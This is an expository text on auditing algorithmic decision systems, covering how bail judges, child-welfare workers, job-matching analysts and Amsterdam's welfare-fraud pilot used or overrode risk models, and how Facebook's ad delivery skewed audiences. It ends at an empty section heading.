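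Conditions also change after a developer finishes testing. Gillis and colleagues simulated a new market by removing 10% of repaying borrowers from the records used for auditing and testing. They had previously cut one credit model's gap by 10.6 points, but in the simulated market they could find a reduction of 4.4 points. Any fault in the label also affects the results of offline tests.

The largest omission from these experiments is the people who use the results. If a recruiter reads every résumé and ignores the model's choice, a three-point gap in the model's choices could disappear before anyone is hired. The gap could also affect applicants in full, since participants in some experiments have followed a language model's biased advice.

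## Experiments and field studies of people using algorithmic advice

A model's output usually goes to a person, who can accept it, adjust it or ignore it. At the retail chain, the second of the two equally accurate screens advanced 90 applicants from group A and 80 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.89. Suppose a recruiter reviews the 230 rejections and reinstates 20 people, 18 of them from group A. The totals become 108 and 82, and the ratio falls to 0.76. The recruiter has changed fewer than one in ten of the rejections, but the overall process now fails a test that the software alone passes. If 18 of the 20 had come from group B instead, the totals would have been 92 and 98. The framing trap explains why a guarantee about the software doesn't cover the final decision, but only studies of real people can show which group their changes tend to favor.

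Researchers have named three common responses to algorithmic advice. *Automation bias* is relying too heavily on an automated tool. It leads to errors of omission, in which people fail to notice that the tool has gone wrong, and errors of commission, in which they follow it despite contrary evidence. *Algorithm aversion* is being less tolerant of an algorithm's mistake than of the same mistake by a person. *Selective adherence* is following advice more readily when it fits one's beliefs about the person concerned. Automation bias passes on the tool's disparities, whereas selective adherence can create a disparity even when the tool has none.

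### Online experiments

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied how people use a risk score that would pass an ordinary technical review. They trained a model on records of US felony defendants released before trial. Of these defendants, 29.8% missed a hearing or were arrested again. The model used five facts, including age and previous arrests, but not race or gender. It was well calibrated and about as accurate as COMPAS. The researchers recruited 554 people online, who each read profiles of 25 defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to violate the terms of release. The profiles contained the same five facts plus the defendant's race and gender. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's score.

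To measure the score's influence on predictions about a defendant, Green and Chen used a simple ratio:

influence = (t − c)/(r − c)

Here c is the average prediction by participants who did not see the score, t is the average by those who did, and r is the score. If people without the score predict a risk of 30%, the score is 50%, and people who see it predict 40%, the influence is 10/20, or 0.5. A value of 0 means participants ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it.

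When the score indicated a higher risk, its influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants than for White defendants. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the score when the defendant was Black. Both percentages are relative, so the effect on any one prediction may be small. If the influence were 0.5 for a White defendant, it would be about 0.63 for a Black defendant, and the prediction in the example would be 42.6% instead of 40%. A court that examined only the model would have found no evidence of this difference.

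Participants who saw the score still made less accurate predictions than the score alone. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to perform, and their opinions of the score's accuracy and fairness were unrelated to how accurate and fair it actually was. The experiment's main weakness is that the participants were not judges. The experiment also randomised who saw the score but not the defendants' race, so the racial comparison is less reliable than the comparison between people with and without a score.

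*No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 study by Wilson and colleagues, examined how biased AI recommendations affect hiring decisions. *BiasLab* (2026), which measures the leanings of language models on workplace questions, reports that people who worked without AI selected candidates from different groups at equal rates. People who received recommendations from a race-biased AI selected the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't describe typical reliance. Because the unaided choices were even, the participants' existing preferences probably don't explain the gap. This looks like automation bias, unlike the uneven responses in Green and Chen's experiment, which look like selective adherence.

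Scores may also change what people are trying to achieve. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that many government decisions balance risk against other goals. If a score makes officials give more weight to risk and less to those goals, better predictions could lead to worse decisions. This shift in priorities would be an example of the ripple effect trap.

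### Judges in Kentucky and elsewhere

In 2011 Kentucky began requiring a risk assessment to inform every pretrial release decision. The tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90% of defendants. According to Green and Chen, however, the rate at which judges granted such release rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back towards its earlier level.

The response also varied by place. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study, which Narayanan quotes, found that the change helped White defendants more than Black defendants. Judges in mostly White rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban counties, but within each county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups.

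Judges can treat Black and White defendants alike within each county and still produce a statewide racial gap in release rates. Suppose a rural county has 900 White and 100 Black defendants, an urban county has 500 of each, and judges in both release 30% of everyone. After they start using the tool, the rural judges release 50% and the urban judges 35%, still without regard to race. The combined release rate is now 44.6% for White defendants and 37.5% for Black defendants, where there was no gap before. Auditing the tool or either county alone would not reveal this gap. Green and Chen report that the Kentucky tool had no effect on racial disparities, which fits the comparison within counties but not the statewide one.

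A risk tool may give only a prediction, such as "moderate risk", or may also recommend a decision. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in Kentucky in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that adding recommendations changed the judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

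Albright argues that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official advice was to release. The results are consistent with this explanation, but they are not direct evidence of the judges' motives. If it is right, people sometimes follow an algorithm because it protects them, whether or not they trust it. Two courts using the same model could get different results if only one prints a recommendation beside the score.

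Elections have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by released defendants changed little. An evaluation of the same tool with the same judges could therefore give different results depending on how close it is to an election.

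Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges in their study performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and Narayanan notes that these judges seem to use information the algorithm lacks.

An override is harder to call a mistake when the decision has purposes that the score leaves out. Narayanan reports that in Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study of criminal sentencing in Virginia, judges often overrode the risk assessment because they regarded young defendants as less culpable. Young people may well be more likely to reoffend, but a sentence is also a judgment about blame. Bail is closer to a pure prediction problem because guilt is not supposed to affect it. This defence therefore does less to excuse the poor overrides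 that Angelova and colleagues found in bail decisions.

### What child-welfare workers knew

Judges in Kentucky also appear to have widened the racial gap in bail decisions when they departed from an algorithmic tool's recommendations. A 2019 study by Albright suggested that their decisions with the tool were more racially unequal than either its recommendations or their earlier decisions. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes that result and reports the opposite pattern in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

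Since August 2016, Allegheny County staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which families to investigate after reports of possible child abuse or neglect. In the tool's first version, one model predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and another predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Workers saw the higher of the two scores, on a scale from 1 to 20. The tool drew on county records of earlier reports, crime, mental-health treatment and public benefits.

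Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. The policy would have covered 71% of Black children and 51% of White children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 61.8% of Black children and 52.8% of White children, a gap of 9 points.

To find out why, the researchers observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. The workers had several kinds of information that the model lacked or, in their view, used badly:

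- **The current allegation.** A caseworker wanted to investigate a mother accused of withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine, despite a low score, because the accusation was serious and someone had made a similar one before.
- **The child's present situation.** One family scored 20, the maximum, after long use of public mental-health services. But the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no point in an investigation.
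- **Why a family had a long record.** Nine of the 13 said that the tool scored families too high if they used public services and too low if they didn't. A family with private insurance can see a private therapist and leave no trace in county data.
- **Who makes reports.** Five caseworkers took account of racial bias in reporting. One described a boy who needed nine root canals and believed that his dentist had not reported the family because the boy was White.

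Workers also judged whether old facts were still relevant. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, quotes one who thought that a prison term ten years earlier had nothing to do with the present report. Discounting past contact with public agencies narrowed the racial gap because Black families had more of it on average, though most of these adjustments were not attempts to equalise rates by race.

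The interviews support this explanation less firmly than the examples might suggest. They took place in July 2021, at least three years after the decisions in the data, and the county had by then replaced the first version of the tool. The researchers also showed workers the racial statistics before asking how they made fair decisions, which may have encouraged workers to give flattering accounts of their own decisions.

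### The dispute over Allegheny

Shortly before the team presented the study at a conference in spring 2022, the county supplied corrected data, and the team repeated its analysis. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, found that the main result held:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
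|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, "mandatory" cases only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

But the corrected data reversed another result. In the original data, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. After the correction, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think these data can show which is more accurate. In any case, a decision to investigate can affect whether a child later enters foster care, so the outcomes under the tool's choices are partly unknown.

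The corrected figures also weaken the comparison. The researchers chose a cut-off of 15 partly because it would lead to about as many investigations as the workers ordered. With the new data, it covers about 59% of Black and White children, compared with the workers' 47%, so the hypothetical policy is now considerably harsher overall. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because even if the county investigated only the "mandatory" cases, those with the highest foster-care scores, the gap would be 11.7 points, which is still larger than the workers'.

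The first two rows of the table show that the workers' gap was 7.8 points before the tool and 7.1 points after it, a change so small that they might have been ignoring the scores. Evidence from a technical fault suggests that they were not. For part of its first year and a half, the tool displayed some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that workers' decisions had moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced, but that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, apparently because they noticed a problem without being told.

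Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, give the tool much more of the credit. They call Cheng and colleagues' comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never intended the tool to work without people. They instead compare decisions before and after the county introduced it, using 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child. After its introduction, the gap shrank by 3.3 points. The racial gap in removals from home within three months also fell by about half, though that estimate is less certain.

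Much of the improvement seems to come from a rule attached to the scores. If a family scores above 17 and has a child aged 16 or under, the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception. Among high-risk reports, the racial gap in investigations fell by 6 points, or 65%. Missed cases, in which staff declined to investigate and the child entered foster care within six months, also fell in this group for both Black and White children. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore warn that a tool without such a default may have different effects.

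Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan's study has weaknesses too. They built the tool under contract with the county, as they disclose. The county did not introduce it at random, so they have to assume that the racial gap would have followed its earlier trend without the tool. The overall gap in investigations fell sharply in the first year and then rebounded, although the reduction among high-risk reports lasted. They also use foster care placement to identify children who needed an investigation, but racial bias can affect placement decisions as well.

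The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Cheng and colleagues ask what would happen if the county removed the workers, which some critics fear it might do to save money. Rittenhouse and colleagues ask what happened when it added the tool. Both can be right if workers and the tool together produce a smaller gap than either would alone. The size of the tool's benefit remains uncertain, partly because one study begins in 2015 and counts children, while the other goes back to 2010 and counts reports.

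### A randomised trial in Colorado

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems, but few researchers have run one with officials making real decisions. In 2023, Kosuke Imai and colleagues described a trial of a pretrial risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin, that involved only one judge. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a much larger trial in a Colorado child-protection agency, with 4,681 children and about 170 workers, who met in teams of about five to decide which families to investigate.

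The tool predicted the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. It used neither race nor the current allegation, and the workers already had access to nearly all its inputs. The teams could see the score for about half of households, chosen at random. They wrote it down in at least 73% of these cases and were free to ignore it.

Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with hospital records, which the agency does not control. Their main measure combined six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment, such as those for injuries and exposure to drugs. It fell by 0.05 standard deviations when workers had access to the score. This change is modest, but even foster children, a group in serious danger, differed from other children by only 0.46 standard deviations on this measure. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, although that result on its own narrowly misses the usual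 threshold for statistical significance.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families, either overall or among those with high scores. Notes of their discussions suggest that the score gave them a quick summary of a family's history and let them consider what had changed, such as whether an earlier investigation had already addressed the problems behind a high score. An auditor who measured only how often workers followed the score might have concluded that the tool had no effect.

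The findings on race are much weaker. Workers without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a low-risk Black child than another low-risk child, while workers with the score investigated both at similar rates. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The racial, ethnic and income gaps in harm also appeared to shrink by half or more, but chance could explain these reductions. An earlier version of the paper reported that the reductions were jointly highly significant, but Grimon and Mills later traced that result to a software problem.

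They also estimate that workers using the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. This estimate relies on modelling, because the law did not allow a trial in which the algorithm made the decisions.

### Why laboratory and field results differ

Participants in Green and Chen's experiment made worse predictions than the score did, while the Colorado teams used a score to make better decisions. Access to information the model lacked may explain much of this difference. In the online experiment, the only such information was the defendant's race and gender, so participants had little relevant knowledge with which to correct the model and could easily introduce stereotypes. The Colorado child-welfare workers heard the allegation itself, which their model never used.

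The stakes also differ, but higher stakes don't always lead to better use of advice. In the online experiment, a perfect prediction earned eight cents and a guess of 50% earned six, so participants had little reason to think hard about any one defendant. Judges have far more to lose, but the election study shows that this pressure can increase detention without a clear benefit to safety.

Online participants spent about 20 minutes on average, too little to learn how a tool behaves. Professionals use one for years, but they learn from experience only if they find out what happened next. Before the Allegheny tool was introduced, call screeners almost never found out how their cases ended. A short experiment also cannot show whether an effect will last. The initial rise in releases in Kentucky, for example, did not last.

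Experiments usually leave out local rules, but a supervisor's signature, a printed recommendation or a team discussion can change the result even when the model stays the same. Professional training alone can't explain the contrast between Kentucky and Allegheny, because officials in both places were experienced but worked on different problems under different rules.

The laboratory studies are better at isolating a mechanism, and the field studies at measuring what a particular institution does. The 25.9% figure is not an estimate of bias among judges, nor does the Colorado result show what would happen in another agency.

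### Human oversight as a safeguard

Organisations often answer worries about biased software by promising that a person will make the final decision. Ben Green argued in 2022 that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make faulty tools seem legitimate. Narayanan describes vendors who sell a tool as full automation and, when it makes errors, point to fine print that leaves the decision to a human. The fine print affects who is blamed for errors but doesn't make the human better at catching them.

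The experiments support much of Green's criticism. People followed biased hiring advice, could not tell how accurate or fair a score was, and often made worse decisions when they overrode one. The Allegheny fault is the best evidence against it, because workers there resisted wrong scores during their ordinary work. They had independent information about each family and the authority to disagree, and a second person reviewed each case. A recruiter who sees only a ranked list of names has none of these advantages.

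Human review also takes time. If an agency asks workers to check every score but gives them no extra time, they may approve whatever they see. Requiring a written reason for each override would record why workers disagree with the tool, but it could also discourage them from correcting it, because accepting a wrong score is easier if approvals need no explanation.

Testing the person and the tool together is more reliable. The retail chain could hide the score for a random half of its applicants and compare whom its managers hire with and without it. With 400 applicants, however, each half would include only about 100 people from each group. If selection rates were between 35% and 50%, chance alone could make the measured gap between the groups differ by almost 20 percentage points from one half to the other. To detect a smaller difference, the chain would have to combine several years of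 hiring or work with other employers that use the same tool in the same way.

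## Audits and pilots of whole decision processes

A trial that compares recruiters who see a score with recruiters who don't covers two steps of a process that may have seven. Before anyone sees a score, an employer has described the job and someone has chosen search terms that exclude most people. To follow applicants through the whole process, an auditor needs the organisation's working records, which few outsiders obtain. An audit of a public job-matching service in Barcelona and a pilot (a limited live trial) of a welfare-fraud model in Amsterdam provide two unusually full accounts. Researchers have also audited online advertising from outside, with no more access than any paying customer has.

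### Seven stages in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city council's development agency, matches registered job seekers with employers' vacancies. Its analysts look for candidates on TalentClue, a platform that a private vendor supplies. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each of which pairs one candidate with one vacancy. The process has seven stages:

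1. An employer submits a vacancy with its requirements, hours and pay.
2. The agency assigns the vacancy to one analyst.
3. The analyst translates the requirements into keywords and filters.
4. The analyst uses these to search TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns a list of matching profiles.
6. The analyst reviews the profiles and draws up a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people from the shortlist and makes the final choice.

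Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those whom employers hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. A registered woman was therefore about 93% as likely as a registered man to get a job, which is an impact ratio comfortably above 0.8. The picture changed when Galdón-Clavell divided the vacancies by pay and hours and compared how often women and men reached the shortlist:

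| Type of job | Women's shortlisting rate | Men's shortlisting rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men when competing for low-paid and part-time jobs, but worse for other jobs. Analysts also matched women with lower-paying vacancies. The average minimum salary was €16,492 for women and €17,639 for men, and this gap appeared in 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted. In healthcare, where women were 70.7% of matched candidates, their share was 4.9 percentage points higher among those shortlisted.

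### How an even total can hide uneven parts

A process can treat women and men equally in total and unequally in most of its better jobs if the two groups are in the running for different kinds of work. Here is an invented agency that considers 1,000 women and 1,000 men:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time jobs: considered | 400 | 600 |
| Full-time jobs: hired | 30 (7.5%) | 60 (10%) |
| Part-time jobs: considered | 600 | 400 |
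| Part-time jobs: hired | 90 (15%) | 60 (15%) |
| All jobs: hired | 120 (12%) | 120 (12%) |

The impact ratio is 0.75 for full-time jobs but exactly 1 overall, because more of the women than of the men are considered for part-time jobs, which are easier to get at this agency.

In Barcelona, the mix of jobs is unlikely to be the whole explanation. At the rates Galdón-Clavell reports, women would match men overall only if about nine in ten of their entries were for part-time jobs. Another possible explanation is that the reassuring total counts hires, whereas the table by job type counts shortlist places, and employers choose whom to hire from the shortlists. If employers hired shortlisted women at 1.2 times the rate of shortlisted men, a shortlisting ratio of 0.786 would become a hiring ratio of 0.94.

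The total is also based on few hires, probably fewer than about 3,300, or less than 1% of the entries, because a difference of 1.7 percentage points would be statistically significant with more hires than that. The agency does not systematically collect results from employers, so its hiring records may be incomplete.

The Barcelona figures are stronger evidence against relying on totals than against auditing only a model. Galdón-Clavell presents the contrast between the total and its parts as evidence of what auditors miss when they examine only a model, but the 49.8% figure is the outcome of all seven stages, so an auditor who relied on it would be examining the whole process too coarsely. Auditing the software alone would require comparing the profiles that TalentClue returned with those it left out, and the agency keeps no record of the profiles left out.

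### What the agency could not see

TalentClue's vendor did not give Barcelona Activa or the audit team its rules for matching and ranking candidates, the weight it puts on each signal, or the results of any fairness tests it may have run. The agency was therefore using a search tool without knowing whether it matched exact words or similar meanings. That difference could determine whether a woman who wrote "led a team" appeared in a search for "manager".

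The agency also kept no record of the keywords that analysts chose or their reasons for leaving someone off a shortlist. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded how often they did so. If an analyst had filtered out women, the data would look the same as if a ranking formula had put them on page ten of the results. Galdón-Clavell therefore does not try to estimate how much the platform, the analysts and the mix of candidates each contributed to the disparity.

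The records also lack candidates' qualifications, skills and experience, so they cannot show whether analysts passed over women who were as well qualified as the men they chose. About 24% of entries do not give the candidate's gender, which matters because the ratio of 0.786 is so close to the threshold. One person can appear in many entries, so the entries are not fully independent and the significance tests probably overstate the certainty of the results.

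Some results for smaller groups are weaker still. Only 10 of 285 non-binary candidates (3.51%) reached a shortlist. At the men's rate of 11.89%, about 34 would have. Galdón-Clavell treats this finding as indicative. The figures for candidates from outside the EU are inconsistent. The audit reports 242 such candidates and says the agency forwarded 0.077% of them to employers, which is less than one person.

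Nobody over 55 appears in the data, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Galdón-Clavell lists several possible reasons, including a failure to reach older people, exclusion by analysts or employers, and an age cutoff applied during dataset preparation. It would be remarkable for a public agency to deal with no one over 55 in five years, so a cutoff seems at least as likely as discrimination. Even if a cutoff explains the gap, the agency could not use these records to check how it treats older workers.

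### A gap that moved

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%, perhaps because each vacancy had more applicants. Galdón-Clavell concludes that it is impossible to tell from the totals whether women's treatment improved.

If women and men each supplied half the entries, their rates were about 14.8% and 21.3% in 2017, a ratio of 0.69, and about 8.4% and 9.7% in 2022, a ratio of 0.87. Halving both 2017 rates would have reduced the gap from about 6.5 points to about 3.3. So roughly three-fifths of the narrowing follows from the general decline, and the rest is a relative gain for women. That gain may reflect a change in who applied or which jobs they applied for.

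An auditor who visited only in 2017 would have reported a serious disparity, while one who visited only in 2022 would have passed the agency, although nobody documented a change to the software or an effort to fix the problem. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring as well as periodic audits. Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas, which sells audits and so has an interest in this advice, but the figures support it. Monitoring would help only if the agency tracked the gap by type of job, because the total hid the problem.

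### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to build fairness in before decisions were made, whereas Barcelona's auditor arrived afterwards. When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the year a national scandal over childcare benefits broke, the city began to design Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, catch a larger share of faulty applications and avoid bias.

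The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the city built its welfare model. Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They gave it 15 features, such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. They also chose a model whose scores people can trace back to individual features.

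The past investigations used to train Amsterdam's welfare fraud model were a poor sample of future applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, over 50% of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they normally dealt with. The city also admitted that the label depended on subjective judgment.

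### Choosing what to equalise

The city had to decide what a fair model would look like. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share (wrong flags as a share of all applicants) | 13.7% | 17.7% |

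Three of the measures suggest that the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, and one suggests the opposite. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that every group should bear the same burden of needless investigations.

This choice is practical because officials can calculate the false positive share without the missing outcomes of people the model did not flag.

Another drawback of the standard is that the city could meet it in full and still leave honest people from one group at greater risk of a wrong flag. The figures in the table imply that about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in this dataset deserved investigation. If the city had made the false positive share 14% for both groups, those wrong flags would have fallen on the 53% of Dutch applicants and the 40% of non-Dutch applicants whose files were in order. An honest Dutch applicant would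 then have faced a 26% chance of a wrong flag, and an honest non-Dutch applicant a 35% chance.

### From one bias to its opposite

In 2022 the city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they replace a human process, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

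The developers responded by *reweighting* the training data, which means making some records count more than others. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants carry the label "investigation-worthy". A developer can multiply each of the 60 by 0.83 and each of the 40 by 1.25, and adjust the records without the label in the opposite direction. Half of each group then counts as investigation-worthy, and the model is less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as signs that someone should be investigated.

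On the test data, this almost eliminated the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants, and the city's internal tests found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and so did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people in how often a flag was wrong. The theorem from the COMPAS dispute rules out equality on every measure at once, but it does not prevent a developer from improving several unequal measures together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

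The pilot took place in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It flagged more people for investigation than the city had intended and was barely better than the old process at finding faulty applications. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot.

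### Chance, new applicants or subjective labels

Lighthouse Reports gives no significance tests for the pilot, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose that half of 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men and about 17% of the women, a rate 22% higher. If the model's true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 30% of men and 36.6% of women, that probability would be only about 0.5%. The pilot did flag too many people, so the higher rates are possible. But the analysis covered eight ways of dividing applicants, by gender, age, nationality and parenthood, which makes a large gap in one of them less surprising.

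The gender gap may therefore have been due to chance. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city would have needed roughly 4,300 applications for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive shares of 14% and 17%. At the pilot's pace, it would have received them in under a year.

Reweighting alone cannot explain the reversal, because the same reweighted model looked fair on the older applications and unfair on the new ones. The people who applied in the summer of 2023 may have differed from those who applied in 2021, when the pandemic was still affecting work. The threshold was also probably too low, since the developers had trained the model on a population in which suspicion was far more common. Lighthouse Reports points out that a higher threshold would have produced fewer wrong flags but would not obviously have removed the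 new bias.

The disparity may also come from the labels. A flag counts as wrong only if an investigator decides that the application was in order. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, more flags on Dutch applicants would look mistaken, whether a caseworker or a model had raised them. The caseworkers and the pilot model both appeared to err against women and Dutch nationals, which is suggestive. But no one has tested this explanation, and it would not account for the original model's results.

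The remaining evidence is too weak to decide between these possibilities. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, so there was no parallel human process to compare it with. When the city later re-ran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its results for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its bias report.

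### An unsound idea or a return to biased caseworkers

Critics of Smart Check think the city should never have built it. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned before the pilot that correcting for nationality would not protect people with a combination of traits, such as migrant women. The larger gap for parents after reweighting supports the general worry. De Zwart also objected to using past data to judge citizens' future behaviour. That objection fits Smart Check less well, because the model estimated whether something was wrong with an existing application.

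The Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop age and several other features but in March 2022 called for an end to the project. It argued that checking everyone by algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The figures partly support this objection. If 3% of applicants are committing fraud and officials flag 7%, at least four in seven flagged people are not committing fraud, even if officials catch every case. But investigations also uncover honest mistakes that could later leave people in debt, and the city hoped to prevent these too.

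The argument has since widened beyond Amsterdam. Van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International* that the organisation wants a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and an immediate stop to their use by public bodies. The researcher Hilde Weerts finds it difficult to say whether such algorithms should be used, but suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that it may be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

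Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, draws a different lesson, that stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council did not dispute the point about caseworkers and said her group had always considered the existing process discriminatory.

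Both readings can be correct, because they compare Smart Check with different alternatives. Berkers compares it with the caseworkers. A fair test of that comparison would randomly assign applications to the model or a caseworker, then have investigators judge them without knowing which had flagged them. The critics compare it with a city that investigates fewer people, or that, as de Zwart proposed, uses an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Whether that would be a better use of the roughly €500,000 the project cost cannot be determined by measuring false positives.

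### Job and housing advertisements

In Barcelona and Amsterdam, people knew they had applied for something, but a job advertisement can exclude people who never learn that the job exists. Those people are missing from the employer's selection rates.

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) placed hundreds of ads on Facebook to find out who saw them. They varied the ads but kept the targeting instructions identical. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% White, ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female, and ads for jobs at taxi companies reached an audience that was 75% Black. Some housing ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached an audience that was about 51% Black.

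Facebook produced these differences through the auction in which ads compete for each user's attention. The platform ranks an ad largely by multiplying the advertiser's bid by an estimate of how likely the user is to respond. Suppose an employer bids $2 per click on a job ad, and the platform predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. Showing the ad is then worth six cents for a man and four cents for a woman. If a rival ad is worth five cents for everyone, the job ad wins every auction for men and none for women. The employer did not ask to exclude women, but a difference of one percentage point in predicted click rates has excluded all of them.

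Ali and colleagues found evidence that the platform made such predictions before any user had reacted. They made stereotypically male and female pictures over 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. The ads still went to measurably different audiences, so software had apparently classified the images. The audience for the same ad also varied with budget, from over 55% men on a very low budget to under 45% men on a high one, probably because other advertisers were bidding more for women.

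*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tests whether qualifications explain gender differences in who sees job ads, since a platform could say that more men are qualified for lumber work. The researchers ran pairs of ads at the same time for jobs that need similar skills at companies with different workforces. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers are men, and at Instacart, where more than half are women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a larger share of men than the Instacart ad. Because the two jobs need similar skills, qualifications cannot easily explain the difference.

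LinkedIn does not tell advertisers the gender of the people who see an ad, so the researchers uploaded a list of men from one half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other half, and inferred viewers' gender from their location. They found no significant skew on LinkedIn, but this does not prove fairness, because in samples near the study's minimum of 340 views per ad, a gap of less than about 7.5 percentage points would not have counted as significant.

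### Meta's correction

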